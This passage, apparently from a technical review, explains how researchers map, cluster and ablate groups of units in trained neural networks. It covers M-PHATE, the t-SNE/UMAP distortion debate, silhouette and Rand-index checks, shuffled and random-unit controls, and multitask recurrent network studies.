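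Gigante and colleagues then measured how many of a unit's nearest neighbours in the original activations remained its neighbours on the map. They compared PHATE with t-SNE, with diffusion maps, which take their coordinates from the eigenvectors of *P*, and with Isomap, which measures distance along the shortest path through a graph of neighbours. They ran each method both with the M-PHATE links ("multislice") and in its standard form, which treats all points alike. The last row of the table gives the approximate score of a random arrangement, calculated from the numbers of units and epochs.

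| Method | Neighbours kept within an epoch, of 10 | Neighbours kept within an epoch, of 40 | Neighbours kept for the same unit across epochs, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Multislice diffusion maps | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Multislice t-SNE | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Multislice Isomap | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Standard diffusion maps | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Standard t-SNE | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
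| Standard Isomap | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Standard PHATE | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Random arrangement | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

M-PHATE is clearly the best at preserving a unit's nearest neighbours within an epoch, but about three quarters of the ten units closest to a given unit on the map are not among the ten that respond most similarly to it. The map is better suited to showing broad changes than to deciding which units belong in a group.

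Standard t-SNE scores hardly better than chance within an epoch, but this doesn't mean it is bad at mapping units. The data contain 300 versions of every unit, so most of a point's nearest neighbours are probably the same unit at nearby epochs, and t-SNE preserves those almost perfectly. Mapping the 192 units at a single epoch with t-SNE would be a different test, and more relevant to someone who wants to find groups in a trained network.

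The links between epochs can also affect a unit's position on the map. From a unit's final version, the walker can jump to an earlier version and from there to the units that were similar to it at the time. Two units that respond alike after training may therefore be further apart on an M-PHATE map if they responded differently earlier in training.

### When the task changes

Gigante and colleagues used M-PHATE to study networks that learn several tasks in sequence and tend to forget the earlier ones. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units to tell apart five pairs of digits, one pair at a time, for four epochs per pair. Some networks had separate outputs for each pair, some used the same two outputs for every pair, and some had ten outputs, one per digit.

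They trained each design with Adam, with Adagrad and with rehearsal. Adam and Adagrad are algorithms for adjusting the weights. Rehearsal used Adam but also mixed a few saved examples from earlier tasks into later training. With plain Adam, the structure of the map tended to "collapse" when the task switched, meaning the links between units changed abruptly. The collapse was always milder in the second layer than in the first.

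To measure the change, the team clustered the units on the map before and after each switch and compared the two clusterings using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 if the clusterings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. The table gives the average agreement and the final loss over all tasks. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Outputs | Training | Final loss | Agreement between clusters |
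|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each pair | Adam | 0.042 | 0.716 |
| Separate for each pair | Rehearsal | 0.047 | 0.741 |
| Separate for each pair | Adagrad | 0.104 | 0.772 |
| Same two for every pair | Adagrad | 0.462 | 0.768 |
| Same two for every pair | Rehearsal | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| Same two for every pair | Adam | 1.062 | 0.740 |
| One for each digit | Adagrad | 1.884 | 0.632 |
| One for each digit | Rehearsal | 2.904 | 0.614 |
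| One for each digit | Adam | 4.156 | 0.466 |

Gigante and colleagues report a strong negative correlation (−0.94) between agreement and loss. They interpret it as a sign that networks forget when their hidden units change function. The table supports this for networks with one output per digit, where the loss rises as the agreement falls. But with separate outputs, the loss falls as the agreement falls, and the network whose groups changed most had the lowest loss. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from differences between the three designs, which also vary in how hard the task is.

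With separate outputs, later tasks don't change the output weights of earlier ones, which may be why large changes in the hidden units did less harm.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its activations at each step into the next, so a unit has a separate activation for each input, time step and epoch. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extended M-PHATE to such networks by giving each combination of unit, time step and epoch its own point. It links different units if they respond similarly at the same time step and epoch, and links each unit to itself at other time steps and epochs.

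The number of points grows quickly because a full map has one for each unit at every epoch and time step. In one example, a network with 20 units was trained for 200 epochs on sequences of 600 steps. A full map would have 2.4 million points and nearly 3 trillion possible pairs, so the map included only a sample of the epochs and steps.

Xie and colleagues first tested the method, MM-PHATE, on simulated units whose behaviour they knew. All ten units came from a system that settles at a fixed point if a control parameter is negative and oscillates if it is positive. The parameter stayed negative for four units and rose from −1 to 2 over the simulated epochs for the other six. MM-PHATE recovered the change from rest to a regular cycle, while standard methods mostly reflected the growing size of the oscillations and mixed the two groups.

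In another simulation, two groups of units followed the same underlying system, but one group's activations were calculated from a smoothly distorted version of the system's coordinates. MM-PHATE still placed the groups apart. Separate clusters can therefore reflect different ways of encoding the same process rather than different processes.

The network with 20 units was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. It learned to predict the direction of macaques' reaches from recordings of their somatosensory cortex, and reached 74% accuracy on held-out data in one example session. MM-PHATE preserved 62% of a unit's five nearest neighbours at the same step and epoch, compared with 44% for t-SNE and 29% for UMAP. Since each unit has only 19 possible neighbours, a random arrangement would preserve about 26%. As with M-PHATE, the standard methods had to place all steps and epochs on one map,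 which put them at a disadvantage.

Xie and colleagues then measured how widely each unit's points spread over the map across the time steps of an epoch. A wide spread indicates that the unit responds differently at different points in the sequence. They clustered the units by how this spread changed during training and obtained groups of 12 and 8 units. One group kept a wide spread throughout training, while the other's spread fell sharply in later epochs.

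Unlike Meyes and colleagues, the team tested each group as a whole by building a smaller network from it. The network built from units with a lasting wide spread was much more accurate on both training and validation data. This is more direct evidence of a functional difference than colours on a map. However, the groups differ in size, and comparing them with random sets of 12 and 8 units would show how much of the difference in accuracy depends on which units each group contains.

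## Checking that clusters are not artefacts of the map

Before Xie and colleagues could build a smaller network from a group of units, they had to decide exactly which units were in the group. A map only shows points at various distances from each other, so the viewer has to decide where the boundaries are. It can also show gaps that don't exist in the activations.

### Turning points into groups

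The simplest way to find clusters is to circle the points on the map that seem to belong together. The result depends on the viewer and on how the software draws the dots. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found digits of other classes inside apparently pure clusters on maps of a standard digit dataset. They suggest that plotting order may hide these digits, since later dots cover earlier ones.

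Clustering algorithms replace the viewer's judgement with a rule. The most common one, *k*-means, works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups, *k*, and place *k* centres, usually at random.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean position of its points.
4. Repeat the last two steps until no point changes group.

Different starting centres can lead to different groups, and *k*-means always returns *k* groups, even if the data have none.

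Hierarchical clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Suppose six units lie at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 along a line. The algorithm first joins 0 with 1, 10 with 11, and 20 with 21, all at a distance of 1. The next merger joins two pairs whose average distance is 10. This jump from 1 to 10 suggests three groups. The mergers form a tree, or dendrogram, which a researcher can cut at any height. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites Shepard's advice to draw such a hierarchy on top of a map, which also shows which clusters lie near each other.

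HDBSCAN is another hierarchical method. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes it as able to handle noise and clusters of different densities. It first increases the distances around isolated points, so that a few stray points can't connect two clusters. It then builds a tree, ignores branches with fewer points than a minimum cluster size, and keeps the branches that persist over the widest range of densities. It labels the remaining points as noise. The user doesn't choose the number of clusters, but the minimum size strongly affects it. With a minimum of five, HDBSCAN would find none of the three pairs in the example.

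### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its group. If *a* is the point's average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, the score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The silhouette score of a point ranges from −1 to 1. It is near 1 if the point is close to its own group and far from all others, and negative if the point is closer on average to another group than to its own. A point that is alone in its group scores 0 by convention.

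In the example with three pairs, the unit at 10 has *a* = 1. Its average distance is 9.5 to the pair at 0 and 1, and 10.5 to the pair at 20 and 21, so *b* = 9.5 and *s* = 8.5 / 9.5 = 0.89. Averaging over all six units gives a score for the whole grouping. To choose the number of groups, a researcher calculates this average for several numbers and keeps the highest:

| Groups | Average silhouette |
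|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11, 20, 21} | 0.63 |
| {0, 1}, {10, 11} and {20, 21} | 0.90 |
| {0, 1}, {10, 11}, {20} and {21} | 0.60 |

The silhouette score needs at least two groups, so this procedure can never show that there are no clusters. The score can also be high when there are none. If many points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.63. A single score is therefore hard to interpret until a researcher compares it with the score for data known to have no clusters.

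### Clustering the map or the original data

A researcher can run any of these algorithms on the full activation matrix or on each point's two map coordinates. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) used the map coordinates in *Beyond Black Boxes*. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that predicts what a mouse is looking at from recordings of its visual cortex. They passed the activations of 64 units through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations using more units, only a few of which are active at a time. This produced 192 new units, called latents.

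The mice had watched striped patterns drifting in eight directions at five temporal frequencies, which makes 40 combinations. Freeman and colleagues grouped the latents in four steps:

1. They described each latent by 40 numbers, one for its response to each combination, left out latents with almost no activity and z-scored the rest.
2. They reduced the 40 numbers to two with UMAP, using correlation distance, 15 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.1.
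3. They ran HDBSCAN on the two-dimensional map, using Euclidean distance and a minimum cluster size of five.
4. They assessed the clusters with silhouette scores.

One cluster contained 14 latents that responded almost only to patterns drifting at 270 degrees. Freeman and colleagues found this by averaging the latents' own activations, so the description doesn't depend on where UMAP placed the points. But the cluster's boundary does, because HDBSCAN identifies dense regions separated by gaps, and UMAP changes both the density and the gaps. The map also had at most 192 points, and McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500.

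Freeman and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated the silhouette scores from the map or from the 40 original numbers. This matters because scores from the map include any separation UMAP added. Calculating them from the original numbers, with the same correlation distance, would show how distinct the groups are in the activations.

The visualisation tool *ClusterGraph* can reveal clusters that are neighbours only on the map. In one example, its developers used *k*-means to divide a UMAP map into ten clusters, then calculated the distances between those clusters in the original ten-dimensional data and drew them as a graph. The graph doesn't show whether each point is in the right cluster.

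Clustering the full activation matrix avoids the distortions of the map, but with thousands of coordinates, noise can make all distances similar and hide real groups. Researchers often reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA, cluster the result, and use the two-dimensional map only for display.

Agreement between the clusters and the map is weak evidence that the clusters are real. Chari and Pachter point out that common software for single-cell biology passes the same graph of nearest neighbours to both the clustering algorithm and UMAP. If the graph is wrong, both will be wrong in the same way.

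### The dispute over two-dimensional maps

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to map cells from data with one coordinate per gene. Chari and Pachter argue that these maps distort the data so badly that they do more harm than good in exploratory work. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that the maps fail to preserve distances but keep much of the information biologists want.

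Chari and Pachter first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of distinct cells across the two lists that appear in only one list. If the lists share 14 cells, they contain 46 distinct cells, and 32 of those appear in only one list, so the distance is 32/46 ≈ 0.70. The average distance was above 0.7 in every dataset, so a typical cell kept fewer than half of its neighbours.

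One dataset contained about 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells that were all equally far from each other. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but the two kinds looked the same on the map. A flat map cannot show more than three equidistant cells without some distortion.

To show how little the shape of a map can mean, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving the distances between them as far as possible. The elephant map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

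Lause and colleagues reproduced this result but objected to the two measures used, because both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added four measures of neighbourhoods and classes, and compared t-SNE and UMAP with the elephant and two-dimensional PCA. One of the new measures, adjusted mutual information, measures how well a clustering of the map matches the cell types, after correcting for chance agreement.

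| Measure | Result for t-SNE and UMAP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance between lists of 30 neighbours | Above 0.7 on average | Chari and Pachter |
| Correlation between the rankings of cell types by distance, before and after reduction | 0.4 or less | Chari and Pachter |
| Share of ten nearest neighbours kept | Between 15% and 40%, compared with less than 5% for PCA and the elephant | Lause and colleagues |
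| Share of ten nearest neighbours on the map with the same cell type | Above 90%, compared with less than 62% | Lause and colleagues |
| Silhouette score of the cell types on the map | More than 0.3 higher than for PCA and the elephant | Lause and colleagues |
| Adjusted mutual information | More than 0.25 higher than for PCA and the elephant | Lause and colleagues |

Both sides found that the maps lose most of a point's individual neighbours. Lause and colleagues add that the new neighbours usually belong to the same cell type as the point. This isn't true of the elephant-shaped map, so t-SNE and UMAP maps aren't arbitrary in the way that the comparison with it suggests.

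Biologists had assigned the cell types by clustering the same kind of data, which could favour maps that exaggerate clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose types they knew, and got the same result.

The papers conflict on whether a map makes it harder to identify a cell's type from its neighbours. Chari and Pachter found that predictions from 50 neighbours were consistently worse on the map than in higher dimensions. Lause and colleagues, using ten neighbours and partly different datasets, found that predictions from t-SNE and UMAP maps were at least as good as those from the original data. The result may depend on how many cells each type has, since 50 neighbours can't all come from a type with only 30 cells.

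Silhouette scores were also much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in the high-dimensional data are too noisy to be worth preserving. But a score that rises so much during reduction can't be used to judge how well separated the types were beforehand. Lause and colleagues themselves advise against using two-dimensional maps for further calculations and recommend checking any finding in the original data.

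So a cluster on a map of units may well indicate units that respond in a broadly similar way, but its list of members is unreliable. M-PHATE, the best method in its own paper's comparison, kept only about a quarter of a unit's ten nearest neighbours. The more favourable measures rely on established types, which units lack, so a researcher usually can't check whether the units that replace the lost neighbours are of the right type.

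### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data whose clusters are hardly separated.

The reason lies in how t-SNE turns distances into probabilities. Suppose every squared distance *d*² increases by the same amount *C*. Each term in the formula then changes to

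exp(−(*d*² + *C*) / 2σ²) = exp(−*C* / 2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

The new factor, exp(−*C* / 2σ²), appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum in the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the probabilities and therefore the map unchanged.

For example, if points are 1 apart within each of two groups and 5 apart between groups, every point has a silhouette of (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.6 and 32.0 and lowers the silhouette to 0.01, but t-SNE can't distinguish the new dataset from the original.

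UMAP has a similar weakness. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so neighbours at distances of 101, 102 and 103 get the same weights as neighbours at 1, 2 and 3. Bergam and colleagues made a version of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with almost equal distances between the cells. t-SNE produced practically the same map from both versions. UMAP also produced similar clusters, although their positions changed.

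The altered data keep the same order of distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours, but the map no longer shows how much nearer they are than other points. This can help because independent noise in every unit adds roughly the same amount to all squared distances, and a method that ignores this constant can reveal groups hidden by noise. However, it also makes weak groups look as convincing as strong ones.

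Maps of unrelated units are especially likely to mislead. The squared distance between two z-scored units is 2*p*(1 − *r*), where *p* is the number of images and *r* is the correlation between the units. With *p* = 9,984, chance correlations are typically about 0.01 in size, so the squared distances between unrelated units differ by only about 1%. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and produced strikingly different maps by changing the squared distances by about 1% or less. They chose these changes deliberately. Random noise is unlikely to produce such clear patterns, but a weak influence shared by some of the units might.

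A single point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups. When they added one point at the overall mean, it became the nearest neighbour of most other points, and the clusters disappeared from the map.

A silent unit can have the same effect if a researcher z-scores the activation matrix and fills the undefined column with zeros. The silent unit's squared distance to any active unit is then *p*, while the squared distance between two active units with correlation *r* is 2*p*(1 − *r*). Every active unit is therefore closer to the silent one than to any unit whose correlation with it is below 0.5. A single added point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several such points still changed the shapes of UMAP's clusters. This is another reason to remove silent units before drawing a map.

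t-SNE can also hide outliers, because it can't place one point very far from all the others. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 financial records, including 50 cases of fraud that were outliers in the data. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in. A unit unlike any other could similarly look like an ordinary member of a cluster.

### Displaying the distortion

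The 2025 review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* calls for best practices in evaluating and documenting such maps. Some tools help evaluate a map by showing where it distorts the data.

In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) replace each dot with an ellipse that shows how much and in which direction the map stretches distances around that point. They tested this on two simulated clusters, one ten times as wide as the other. UMAP drew both at about the same size, but the ellipses were larger in the narrow cluster, which shows that UMAP had spread it out.

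Their software also finds neighbourhoods that the map has separated. It sorts pairs of nearby points into bins by their original distance, then looks for pairs that are much further apart on the map than others in the same bin. It flags a point if a large enough share of its neighbours are in such pairs. It flagged 72 of the 2,683 blood cells on a UMAP map.

When Sankaran and colleagues started UMAP from random positions instead of its usual spectral layout, it split one type of immune cell into two groups on opposite sides of a large cluster. The two groups shared many neighbours in the original data, so the gap was artificial, but the coordinates alone did not show this.

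They also compared two t-SNE maps of 2,000 cells from Hydra. At a perplexity of 80, the map exaggerated the gaps between cell types. At 500, the main types overlapped more realistically, but the map split some neighbourhoods near the edge across opposite sides. In such cases, a researcher may need different maps to examine different groups.

### Repeating the clustering

The easiest check is to rerun the procedure with other random seeds. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) includes UMAP maps of a dataset of fibre tracts, all drawn with the default settings. In one map, another class appears to cut a large class in two. Measures of precision and recall, which compare the map with the original data, show that this split is an artefact of how UMAP placed the points.

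The adjusted Rand index, which Gigante and colleagues used to compare clusters before and after a change of task, can also compare two runs. It counts the pairs of units that are together in both clusterings and corrects for chance:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (average number of pairs together in one clustering − number expected by chance)

Suppose one run divides six units into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The first run puts 6 pairs of units in the same group and the second puts 7, an average of 6.5. Four pairs are grouped together in both runs. Six units form 15 pairs, so the number of shared pairs expected by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, even though only unit 3 has moved, so a few units can change the index a lot when groups are small.

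The index describes a whole clustering, but a researcher usually also wants to know which groups are reliable. One way to find out is to repeat the run at least 20 times and count how often each pair of units ends up in the same group. Units that are almost always together form a stable core, and those that move between groups are better left out.

The next step is to change the settings, especially the number of neighbours. Chari and Pachter drew the same cells with 5 and 50 neighbours, and some groups that seemed to exist under only one experimental condition disappeared when the number changed. A group of units that appears only for a narrow range of settings deserves little confidence. Clustering the correlation distances directly, without a map, tests whether the group depends on UMAP.

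All these runs use the same activations, so they can't show whether a group exists only in that sample of images. The split-sample check in *FlowGenesis* addresses this, and it also works with silhouette scores. *k*-means always chooses groups that are compact in the data it receives, so even unrelated units get a positive score on the images used for clustering. On new images, these units are no more similar to their own group than to others, and the score falls to about zero or below.

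### Comparing with shuffled data

A researcher can also run the same procedure on data without groups and see what it finds. Xia and colleagues use this approach to test individual points on a map. For each cell, they take the closest 50% of its neighbours in the original data and list their distances from the cell on the map, ordered by closeness in the original data. They then list the same kind of distances for the closest 50% of its neighbours on the map, ordered by closeness on the map. The cell's reliability score is the correlation between the two lists.

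To find out which scores could arise by chance, Xia and colleagues shuffle each gene's values among the cells, draw a new map and recalculate the scores. They call a cell's position dubious if its score is no higher than the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it reaches the highest 5%. In the Hydra data, 4.77% of the cells were dubious at the original perplexity of 40 and 0.51% at 230. Many of the dubious cells formed small clusters of their own, which a viewer could easily have mistaken for separate cell types.

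A sensible check for a map of units is to shuffle each unit's activations separately among the images. Each unit keeps its average activation and its number of zeros, but responds to the same images as another unit only by chance. If the map still has clusters, they reflect how strongly or how often units fire. This test would be particularly useful for the maps of Meyes and colleagues, who apparently used raw activations.

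The same shuffled data give a baseline for the silhouette score. If the real data score 0.35 and 100 shuffled versions all score below 0.10, the units form more distinct groups than chance would produce. The shuffled matrices must go through the whole procedure, including choosing the number of groups, because picking the best of several scores raises the result even for random data.

### Networks trained from different seeds

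A group can pass all these checks and still be specific to one trained network. Training runs start from different random weights and can distribute functions among units differently.

The closest available evidence comes from biology. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained artificial networks to predict how recorded neurons respond to images or videos. The neurons share most of each network, but each neuron has its own list of weights, which is used to describe its function. Clustering these lists groups the neurons, and retraining the network from another seed tests whether the same groups reappear.

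Earlier attempts to group neurons in the mouse visual cortex this way did not produce well-separated clusters, and agreement between training runs was fairly low. Nellen and colleagues therefore added a term to training that favours clustered lists. They first tested this method on the marmoset retina, where biologists have established distinct cell types. Across three seeds, the adjusted Rand index was 0.96, and the clusters closely matched the known types, including one with only five labelled cells. Standard *k*-means was less consistent and depended on its starting centres.

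These seeds changed the model but not the recorded neurons, so each neuron in one clustering had an exact counterpart in the next. In an image classifier, a new seed produces new units, and unit 12 in one network has no particular connection with unit 12 in another, so the adjusted Rand index can't compare their groups directly. One solution is to run the same images through both networks, put all the units in one activation matrix and cluster them together. A group that is a common result of learning the task should contain units from both networks.

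Comparing two networks tests whether a finding applies to networks of this kind in general. A group found in only one of them could still be real, because that network may use those units together while the other solves the task differently.

### Separate clusters or a continuum

Comparing against shuffled data doesn't show whether the units form separate groups or vary gradually. For example, 180 units might each respond most to lines at a different angle, with the angles spaced one degree apart. Units with similar preferred angles respond alike, so clustering them will give a much higher silhouette score than clustering shuffled data. But any boundary between "vertical" and "slanted" units would be arbitrary.

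A stricter comparison uses simulated data that preserve the correlations but have no clusters, such as random points from a single Gaussian with the same means and covariances. If the real data score no higher than the simulated data, there is little reason to divide the neurons into separate groups.

Nellen and colleagues tested reproducibility instead. If the neurons formed, say, 20 distinct types, dividing them into 20 clusters should give more consistent results than dividing them into 10 or 40. In recordings from the visual cortex of seven mice, they tried every multiple of five from 5 to 60 clusters. Their method roughly doubled the adjusted Rand index compared with clustering an ordinary model, but the index had no clear peak. They concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum, though one with meaningful local structure.

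The study also varied how strongly training rewarded clusters. Stronger rewards made the clusters look better separated on t-SNE maps, but beyond a certain strength, the model predicted the neurons' responses less accurately and agreement between seeds stopped improving. The extra separation on the map probably came from removing real differences between neurons.

The lack of a peak doesn't rule out distinct types in the mouse visual cortex. Nellen and colleagues recommend combining functional data with each neuron's shape and genes, which has revealed finer types in the retina than function alone. In an artificial network, a similar result would mean that the boundary of a proposed group is largely the researcher's choice. The group may still be worth ablating, but the researcher should repeat the ablation with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller set to see whether the result depends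 on that choice.

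## Testing a group by removing its units

The units in a cluster that passes these checks respond alike. To find out whether the network needs them, a researcher disables them all together and measures how accuracy changes for each class or task. The result can depend on how the units are disabled, and it means little unless it is compared with the result of disabling other units.

### Ways to disable a group

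Meyes and colleagues set a unit's incoming weights and bias to zero. This silences a ReLU unit but not a softplus unit. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, turns a summed input *x* into ln(1 + *e*ˣ), so a unit with no input still outputs ln 2, or about 0.69. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, worked mostly with softplus units and set the outgoing weights to zero instead, so the unit stays active but nothing receives its output. *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* zeroes both the incoming and outgoing weights, which has the same effect on the rest of the network as zeroing only the outgoing weights.

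All these methods replace the unit's contribution with zero. Replacing the activation with its mean avoids disturbing later layers that rely on a constant output, but it causes a different problem for units that are usually silent. Suppose unit X outputs 5 for every image, and unit Y outputs 10 for trousers and 0 for the other nine classes, which are equally common:

| Method | X, any image | Y, trousers | Y, other classes |
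|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random image | 5 | 0 in nine cases out of ten | 10 in one case out of ten |

Replacing each unit's value with its mean leaves X unchanged but makes Y give a weak "trousers" signal for pullovers and shoes. With ten units like Y, one for each class, this sets all ten to 1, a pattern that no real image produces. Copying the whole group's values from another image avoids such patterns, but the result then depends on the image chosen, so the researcher has to average over many images.

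A group that matters under only one of these methods needs a closer look. If zeroing its output lowers accuracy but replacing the output with its mean doesn't, later layers probably depend on the group's average output rather than on information about particular images.

### Random units as a control

Removing any 40 units from a layer is likely to do some damage. If removing a proposed group of 40 lowers accuracy on sevens by 12 percentage points, the researcher also needs to measure the effect of removing 40 random units. Suppose the researcher tests 999 random sets, and 4 of them cause a loss of at least 12 points. Including the proposed group, 5 of the 1,000 sets do this much damage, so the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.005.

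The random units should come from the same layers as the group. In the Meyes network, 1,024 of the 1,216 units that can be ablated separately are in the fully connected layers, so a random set drawn from the whole network would be mostly fully connected units. Ten kernels are 16% of a convolutional layer, while ten fully connected units are only 2% of theirs, so comparing the effects of removing them would reflect differences between the layers more than the role of the group.

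Matching the random units to the group by number and layer may not be enough. If half the units in a layer never fire, a random set of 40 includes only about 20 active units, and removing almost any group of active units will seem to matter more. Drawing the random units from those with an average activation similar to the group's solves this.

### Removing half a layer

Meyes and colleagues removed random units from one layer at a time, increasing the share from 10% to 50%. Smaller shares hardly changed the accuracy, so they report the results for 50%. For each layer, they removed a random half of the units 100 times and averaged the change in accuracy for each class.

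In the MNIST network, accuracy fell most for sevens and least for threes. Recognition of twos and sevens depended mostly on the third convolutional layer, while recognition of ones, eights and nines depended more evenly on all three. Classes also differed in the Kuzushiji-MNIST network, where one ablation of the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for class 1 and by 0.4 for class 2.

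Meyes and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network uses more of its capacity for sevens than for threes, or that it represents threes more redundantly. But storing threes in several copies would take up more units, not fewer, so the size of the loss can't measure how many units a class uses.

A third possibility is that the damaged network labels more images as threes. A network that labelled every image a three would get all the threes right. Accuracy per class doesn't reveal this, but counting how many other digits the network mistakes for threes would.

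These experiments give a useful baseline for how easily each class is disturbed, but they don't test any particular group. For a group of 20 units in a layer of 512, the chance that a random half of the layer contains all 20 is about 1 in 1.5 million. In nearly every draw, some of the group's units remain, and they may be enough to perform its function.

### Double dissociation

The unequal losses create a problem for anyone looking for a group that recognises sevens. If sevens are easy to disturb, many groups will appear to be specialised for them. Neuroscientists deal with this by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing one group harms one task and spares another, while removing a second group does the reverse. An invented example:

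| Units removed | Accuracy on sevens | Accuracy on zeros |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% |
| Group P | 61% | 98% |
| Group Q | 97% | 64% |
| Random units, average | 90% | 97% |

Sevens seem more fragile than zeros, since they lose 8 points when random units are removed and zeros lose only 2. This could explain the result for P alone, but not why removing Q harms zeros and spares sevens. The two groups must contribute differently to the two classes.

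A double dissociation doesn't prove that the network has two separate parts. If the units' contributions shifted gradually from sevens at one end of a row to zeros at the other, removing the two ends would produce the same table, even with no boundary between them. A double dissociation is also easier to find by chance if the researcher tries many pairs of groups and reports the best one. Choosing the groups on one set of images and measuring the accuracy on another guards against this.

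### One network, 20 tasks

Some of the clearest results come from recurrent networks that perform many tasks. Driscoll and colleagues built on a 2019 experiment in which another team trained a network with 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks at once, similar to those neuroscientists give to monkeys. The network receives one or more directions on a circle, a signal that usually shows when to respond, and a rule signal that identifies the task. In the "go" task it must point in the direction shown, and in the "anti" task in the opposite direction. Other tasks require it to remember a direction, choose the stronger of two signals, or decide whether two directions match.

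The 2019 team described each unit by its task variance, which measures how much its activation depends on the stimulus during a task. For unit *i* and task A,

TVᵢ(A) = average over *j* and *t* of [*r*ᵢ(*j*, *t*) − *r̄*ᵢ(*t*)]²

where *r*ᵢ(*j*, *t*) is the unit's activation at time *t* for stimulus *j*, and *r̄*ᵢ(*t*) is its average over all stimuli at that time.

For example, a unit that outputs 0, 2, 4 and 2 for four directions in the go task has a mean of 2 and a task variance of (4 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2. If it outputs 3 for every direction in the anti task, its task variance there is 0. The unit is more active on average in the anti task, but its output there does not depend on the direction.

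A unit that only signals which task is under way has zero variance within every task, so the analysis leaves it out, even though removing it could greatly impair the network's performance.

Each unit now has 20 numbers, one per task. The team divided these by the unit's highest value so that units with the same pattern would count as similar whatever their strength. They then grouped the units with *k*-means. By silhouette score, about 15 clusters fit best. They also drew a t-SNE map of the units, but only for display, and ran the clustering on the 20 normalized numbers.

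They then removed one cluster at a time and measured the network's performance on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialised for the anti tasks. Two others served decisions based on the first and second types of sensory signal, respectively. Another was active in both simple decisions and decisions that required memory, which suggests that the network used the same units for a step these tasks share.

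To compare two tasks directly, the team used the fractional task variance:

FTVᵢ(A, B) = [TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)] / [TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)]

The measure is 1 if the unit's activation varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. If the variance is 3 in task A and 1 in task B, the measure is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Like activational selectivity, it does not reflect strength, so the team first excluded units with almost no variance in any task.

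The most revealing pair of tasks was two context-dependent decisions. Each stimulus contains two types of signal, comparable to motion and colour, that vary in strength, and the rule determines which type counts. Most units fell into three groups: one active mainly in the first task, one active mainly in the second, and one shared equally. The removals showed a double dissociation, since removing the first group made the network fail the first task but left the other tasks intact, and removing the second group made it fail the second task. Removing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks.

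The connections explained why, since the two private groups inhibited each other and both passed signals to the shared group. The rule signal for the second task also suppressed the first group directly, so those units were silent during that task. The units' responses, the effects of removing them, and their connections all supported the same division into groups.

Not every network had such groups. The team trained 256 networks with different settings, and whether groups formed depended most on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its activation. With ReLU or softplus, more than 80% of the networks that learned all the tasks had more than five clusters. With tanh, which limits activations to between −1 and 1, or a version of tanh without negative values, about 80% had only two, the lowest number the method allowed. Driscoll and colleagues later found clusters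 in tanh networks too, but those clusters weren't made of whole units.

The order of training also affected the groups. When the team trained a network on the tasks in sequence, using a technique that protects weights important for earlier tasks, most units took part in both context-dependent tasks. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks also showed mostly mixed responses. Clear groups in a network trained on everything at once are therefore weak evidence for similar groups in a brain, or in a network with a different training history.

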